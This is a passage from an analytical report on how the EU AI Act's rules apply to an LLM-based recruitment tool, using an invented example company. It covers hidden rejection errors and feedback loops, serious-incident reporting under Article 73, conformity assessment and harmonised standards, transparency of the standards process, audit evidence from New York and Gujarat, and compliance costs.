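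Suppose the tool shortlists 2,000 of the employer's 20,000 applicants. Of those shortlisted, 1,600 are suitable, and the tool misses another 400 suitable people. A year later it shortlists only 1,500, of whom 1,200 are suitable. The recruiters notice nothing, because 80% of the shortlist is still suitable. But if the number of suitable applicants has not changed, the tool now misses 800 of them. If most of the additional 400 are women, performance reviews of the employer's staff will not show that either.

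The best remedy is to review a random sample of rejected applicants. In the first year, recruiters could read 900 of the 18,000 rejected CVs without seeing the scores, which would take 90 hours. If they judged 20 of these applicants suitable, the company could estimate that the tool missed about 400 people, with a 95% interval from roughly 260 to 610. A recruiter's opinion of a CV is only a prediction of performance, so the employer would learn more by interviewing some of the 20. Those interviews would also give the applicants another chance at the job.

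### Feedback loops

Missing outcomes do more harm when a company uses its system's results to build the next version. Suppose the tool's scores come from a small model that the company retrains each year on the employers' latest shortlists. Recruiters tend to follow the tool, so those shortlists largely reflect its scores. People it wrongly rejected never get the chance to show they could do the job, and the new training data record them as unsuitable.

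In a simple version of this loop, the first model shortlists qualified women at 0.95 times the rate of qualified men. Each new version learns that gap and adds another of the same size. The ratio falls to 0.90, 0.86 and then 0.81, so the third version is below the company's limit. If the test labels also came from the shortlists, every version would appear to have a ratio of 0.95, because the test would compare it only with the previous version's decisions.

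Hallucinations can also feed back into the tool's input. Suppose the tool's summary of a CV includes an invented master's degree, and the employer copies the summary into its applicant database. When the person applies for another job there, the tool reads the database entry along with the CV and repeats the degree. A check of the new summary against its sources would pass, because the database entry is now one of them.

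The scoring model learns only between releases, so the main rule for it is Article 10's duty to examine data for bias, rather than Article 15(4). Article 4a(2), which allows deployers to use sensitive data, also specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs.

To break the loop, the company needs some judgements that the tool has not influenced. It could extend the blind reading of rejected CVs to a sample of all applications and use the results as labels for training and testing. It should also mark every summary as machine-written, so that the summary is not used as evidence about the applicant, either by the tool or in a later training set.

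### Complaints and explanations

An applicant can recognise an invented gap in her employment at once, but only if she sees the summary. Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Under the GDPR, applicants can then ask for a copy of their personal data, which should normally include the score and the summary.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the employer what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer properly, someone has to open the log and compare the summary with the CV, which might otherwise never happen. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority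 under Article 85.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how common those faults are. If one affected applicant in fifty complains, two complaints suggest about 100 cases. People who know their rights or write the local language well may also be more likely to complain, so a lack of complaints from one group doesn't show that the tool treats it fairly. When a complaint proves justified, the company should search the logs for similar cases before treating it as a one-off.

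### When is a fault a serious incident?

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. If the same corporate group makes both the system and its language model, the report generally goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

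The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft.

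Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A fault rate well above the declared one would therefore be a malfunction, but the provider must report it only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed consequences. One of the draft's examples of indirect causation is a recruitment system that rejects highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, where the employer considers only the candidates the system selects.

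Systematic discrimination can therefore qualify. But the European Commission's draft would limit reports on fundamental rights to infringements that significantly interfere with them "on a large scale", so that authorities don't receive too many reports that need no action. That aim is sensible, but the Act's definition has no such condition, and the draft doesn't specify how many people count as a large scale. Another of its examples of indirect causation concerns a single person refused a loan. A provider that relied on the limit to leave an infringement unreported would be taking a legal risk.

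| Event | Reportable under the draft? | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Tool excludes applicants because of ethnicity at many employers in one country | Yes | 15 days |
| The same fault affects employers in three countries at once | Yes, and possibly a "widespread infringement" | 2 days if so |
| Invented employment gap costs one applicant an interview | Probably not | None |
| Invented gaps cost hundreds of applicants with foreign names an interview | Probably | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
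| Emergency triage system invents a normal test result, and a patient suffers serious harm | Yes, unless it is a medical device | 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies |
| Weekly chart passes its limit, but nobody finds any harm | No | None |

The two-day deadline also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether it covers hiring bias is uncertain, because a widespread infringement has to harm "collective interests", and the draft's examples of these are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. A company that sells in several countries should still be prepared to meet the deadline.

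These periods are maximums, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the facts are still unclear, it can send an incomplete report first.

Under the draft, an employer that discovers a serious incident has 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't respond within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's duties. For medical devices, and for credit scoring by financial firms that already report incidents under other EU rules, only infringements of fundamental rights fall under Article 73. A bank would have to report a model that systematically refused loans to people from minority neighbourhoods.

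The provider must also investigate, but until it has notified the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among such alterations. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the duty to correct a non-compliant system immediately. The software company should preserve the logs, settings and version details, notify the authority, and then switch off the summaries or return to an older version, all on the same day if possible.

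The start date for reporting is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's effective date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the better reading is that the company has nothing to report under Article 73 before then. A tool exempt under Article 111(2), the rule for systems already on sale, could stay outside the monitoring and reporting duties altogether, although equality and data protection law would still apply.

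## Who checks the evidence, and what does following a standard prove?

The software company that makes the recruitment tool sets its own limits, runs its own tests and writes its own reports. Under the AI Act it also decides whether the results are good enough for the tool to go on sale. No outside body has to look at the evidence beforehand, and an authority might never ask for it. All figures for the tool and the company are again invented.

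### Two kinds of conformity assessment

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before release. Article 43, in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, provides two procedures. Under Annex VI, known as internal control, the provider assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, the assessor is a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation that a Member State has approved for the work.

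| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise a notified body |
| Medical devices and other products under Annex I | Whoever the product law names, usually a notified body |

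Under internal control, the company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. By signing, it takes responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years.

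A notified body goes further by auditing the quality management system and examining the technical file, with access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for products, and the body carries out periodic audits during that time. A buyer can tell the two procedures apart by the CE marking, which carries the notified body's number if one took part. The recruitment tool's marking will have no number because no notified body assesses it.

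Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they apply standards that cover the requirements for the system, and those standards do not exist yet. Unless some are ready before December 2027, a notified body will have to assess every new biometric system in Annex III. But the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the Omnibus that Member States have been late in setting up their frameworks for conformity assessment.

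For products, the Omnibus added an assessment of the Article 17 quality system to the procedure under product law. It also clarified that a manufacturer does not need an assessment by an outside body merely because its product contains a high-risk safety component. Notified bodies already approved under product law have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to their clients.

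Self-assessment is hard to defend on principle for a tool that affects 20,000 applicants a year at one employer. The practical argument for it is that sending every CV-sorting product to a handful of newly approved bodies could delay good tools as well as bad ones. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies could handle the work.

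### What an authority may demand

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, check systems after release. They can demand the technical documentation and the logs, and Article 74 gives them access to the data sets used for training and testing. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient. An authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. Under Article 82, it can also demand action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

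Such a request could follow a complaint about a summary written two years earlier, and the head of testing may have left since then. The company's reports therefore have to make sense to someone who wasn't involved in the testing. An authority that reads "bias test passed" will ask which groups the testers compared, how many CVs they used and who set the limit.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For misleading an authority or a notified body, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, for which the lower one does. If the software company has a turnover of €20 million, it risks at most €600,000 for the first kind of breach and €200,000 for the second.

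### What a cited standard proves

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An authority can rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof. Without the presumption, the provider has to show that its own method is adequate.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to reach this point. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. In July, before the standard became applicable, BSI was promoting it as providing presumption of conformity.

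The presumption's scope depends on the standard's Annex ZA, a table that links its clauses to articles of the Act. The annex reportedly lists only Article 17(1), on the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. A provider should confirm this in its own copy. If the annex lists only these provisions, a provider could follow every clause and still not be presumed to meet the Act's requirements on data, accuracy or risk management.

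Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to challenge. Article 40(1) grants it for the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Omnibus reworded Article 40(2) to require the Commission to request standards that support a presumption for both sections, but it did not change Article 40(1). On a literal reading of Article 40(1), EN 18286 would therefore secure the presumption only for the sentence about technical documentation. The better reading is that Parliament and the Council meant to include Article 17, because otherwise the reference to Section 3 would achieve very little. The company should still keep evidence that its quality system works, in case a court disagrees.

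Osborne Clarke notes that it is also unclear whether the amendment's new wording replaces all of Article 40(2) or only its first part. The rest of Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to request standards for every requirement in Section 2 and to insist that they be clear and consistent. The amending law is meant to speed up the standards, so it would be odd if it had removed those duties by accident.

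### Where the other standards stand

In July 2026 Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents from the European committee on AI standards and 35 in development. Most of the published ones are unrelated to compliance with the Act. The table gives the latest known stage of the documents most relevant to bias and hallucination.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage | Presumption of conformity |
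|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published, with its reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 | Yes, within the limits above |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, which closed in Germany on 11 November 2026 | No |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 | No |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, with a German draft dated November 2026 | No |
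| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 | Projects with a start date of August 2026 | No |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 | No |

The recruitment tool most needs the accuracy standard, which is among the furthest from completion. Even the logging standard would be finished only six months before the recruitment rules begin, and the Commission would still have to review and cite it.

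Until then, a provider must rely mainly on the wording of the Act and a written justification of its own methods. Draft standards can help predict what authorities will expect, but following one has no legal effect. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting where it will be used is presumed to meet Article 10(4), the rule on local conditions, even without a standard. A bank that trains a credit model on data about its own region's borrowers could use this presumption. The software company would struggle to, because it cannot show what data its language model was trained on.

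Article 41 allows the Commission to fill the gap itself by adopting "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, if the standards are late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights and no citation is expected. In early 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had no plans to adopt them and might issue guidance instead. Guidance is quicker to produce but would not give providers the presumption.

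### Who writes the rules, and who may read them?

The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products in private, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights. The group found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025).

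The Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire within the committee, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, since a self-employed consultant could be counted as "independent" in one and as industry in the other. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no list of affiliations either.

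It also defended industry's role. Companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards, so a committee without them would probably write tests that nobody could carry out. That justifies including them, but not keeping their names secret. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working papers to be made public. Publishing the first two would take very little effort and would let readers judge whose interests a clause serves.

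Other civil society groups work inside the committee. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, which it set up in 2023 with Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and describes the result as a stronger safeguard against unsafe or unfair AI.

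These groups have modest resources. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year, and ANEC €1.37 million, for work on standards in all fields. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of specialist skills. A large technology company can assign several engineers to AI standards alone.

Cost is also a barrier to reading the standards. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, more than four times the Estonian price. That is trivial for the software company, but it matters more to a rejected applicant or a works council trying to find out what the company has promised to do, which may take half a dozen such documents.

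The courts have partly answered this objection. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must therefore disclose standards once it has cited them. By that reasoning, anyone can now ask it for EN 18286. The Commission does not accept the same duty for drafts. It maintains that they have no legal effect and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry stage, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

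### The Ombudsman's decision

A deeper complaint is that private committees make value judgements that belong to parliaments. The Commission answers that it supervises the process from start to finish. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. After a standard is cited, Member States and the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

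This is real supervision, and the verdict on ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission is willing to reject a standard. But the Commission also says it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the law. Where the law requires only an "appropriate" level, as it does for accuracy, choices that look technical can decide how much error applicants must tolerate. Parliament can also object only late in the process, when companies may already have built their procedures around the text.

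Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work before approving it and is trying to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

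The Commission acted lawfully, but the Ombudsman agreed with the campaigners that measures so important to EU legislation require openness. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. A new Regulation on European Standardisation could bring more lasting change. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed one to replace the 2012 regulation.

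### Good procedures and bad products

Companies could follow a standard and still sell poor products, even if an open committee wrote it. The best-known European example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants themselves, although it had to act on any evidence that the implants might not comply.

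PIP deceived its auditors, but an honest company can also pass an audit with a faulty product if it measures the wrong thing. If the software company's procedure doesn't cover invented employment gaps, an auditor who checks that staff followed the procedure will find no problem.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards reflects this concern by calling for reproducible tests and for requirements that address the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet the second criterion, because it is about the company. EN 18286 can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to work alone. But the standards on accuracy, bias and data are still missing, so it is the only one a provider can cite, and customers may take it as proof that the product is good.

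An employer can protect itself by asking for results as well as certificates. It is reasonable to ask whether a provider follows EN 18286, but asking how many of its last 1,600 summaries contained an invented qualification will reveal more about the tool.

### Do mandatory checks work?

New York City offers the closest precedent. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

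The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring its duties. Neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell which.

Enforcement was also weak. The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, yet three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

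The EU rules avoid some of these weaknesses. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must still register it, which puts the claim on record. The database entry for a high-risk system must also include the instructions for use, which state the declared accuracy. The possible fines are far larger than New York's. But the EU does not require an independent auditor for hiring tools, as New York does. Authorities that wait for complaints could also repeat New York's experience, because few applicants will know that a summary misdescribed them.

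There is better evidence that audits can change behaviour, though it comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some plants got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund, and other inspectors sometimes repeated the auditor's readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

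An auditor of AI systems has much the same incentives as an auditor of smoke emissions, although software is harder to measure. Under Article 43, a provider that needs a notified body can normally choose which one, and the provider pays for the assessment. The experiment suggests that assigning notified bodies at random and repeating their tests would make these assessments more reliable. For systems that providers assess themselves, an authority could rerun the provider's published test on a few products each year.

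Regulatory sandboxes have produced less evidence so far. Spain's sandbox led to AESIA's practical guides, which help companies understand what the law requires. To show whether such supervision improves products, the authorities would have to publish error rates and differences between groups from before and after a company took part, ideally alongside those of similar companies that did not.

### What compliance costs

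The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that a new quality management system would cost much more, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The first estimates are lower because they assume that many companies already have a quality management system. All these figures predate the widespread use of language models in high-risk systems.

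For the recruitment tool, the lower estimates look far too small. With two reviewers, a single test of 1,600 summaries takes 320 hours, or €16,000 at €50 an hour. The weekly check of 400 summaries costs a further €104,000 a year.

That weekly check costs about 10 cents per CV when spread over fifty employers and a million CVs. A competitor with three customers would pay roughly €1.73 per CV, because it would need almost as large a sample to detect the same fault rate. Small providers could reduce the difference by sharing test sets or reviewers. Checking fewer summaries would cost them even less, but they would take longer to notice a fault.

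On the same figures, the financial case for weekly checks depends heavily on enforcement. The company's maximum fine of €600,000 is less than the cost of six years of checks. A company that weighed only the fine against that cost would do better to skip the checks unless it expected the maximum fine at least once every six years or so. Other costs may matter more, such as an order to withdraw its only product or the loss of customers after a discrimination case.
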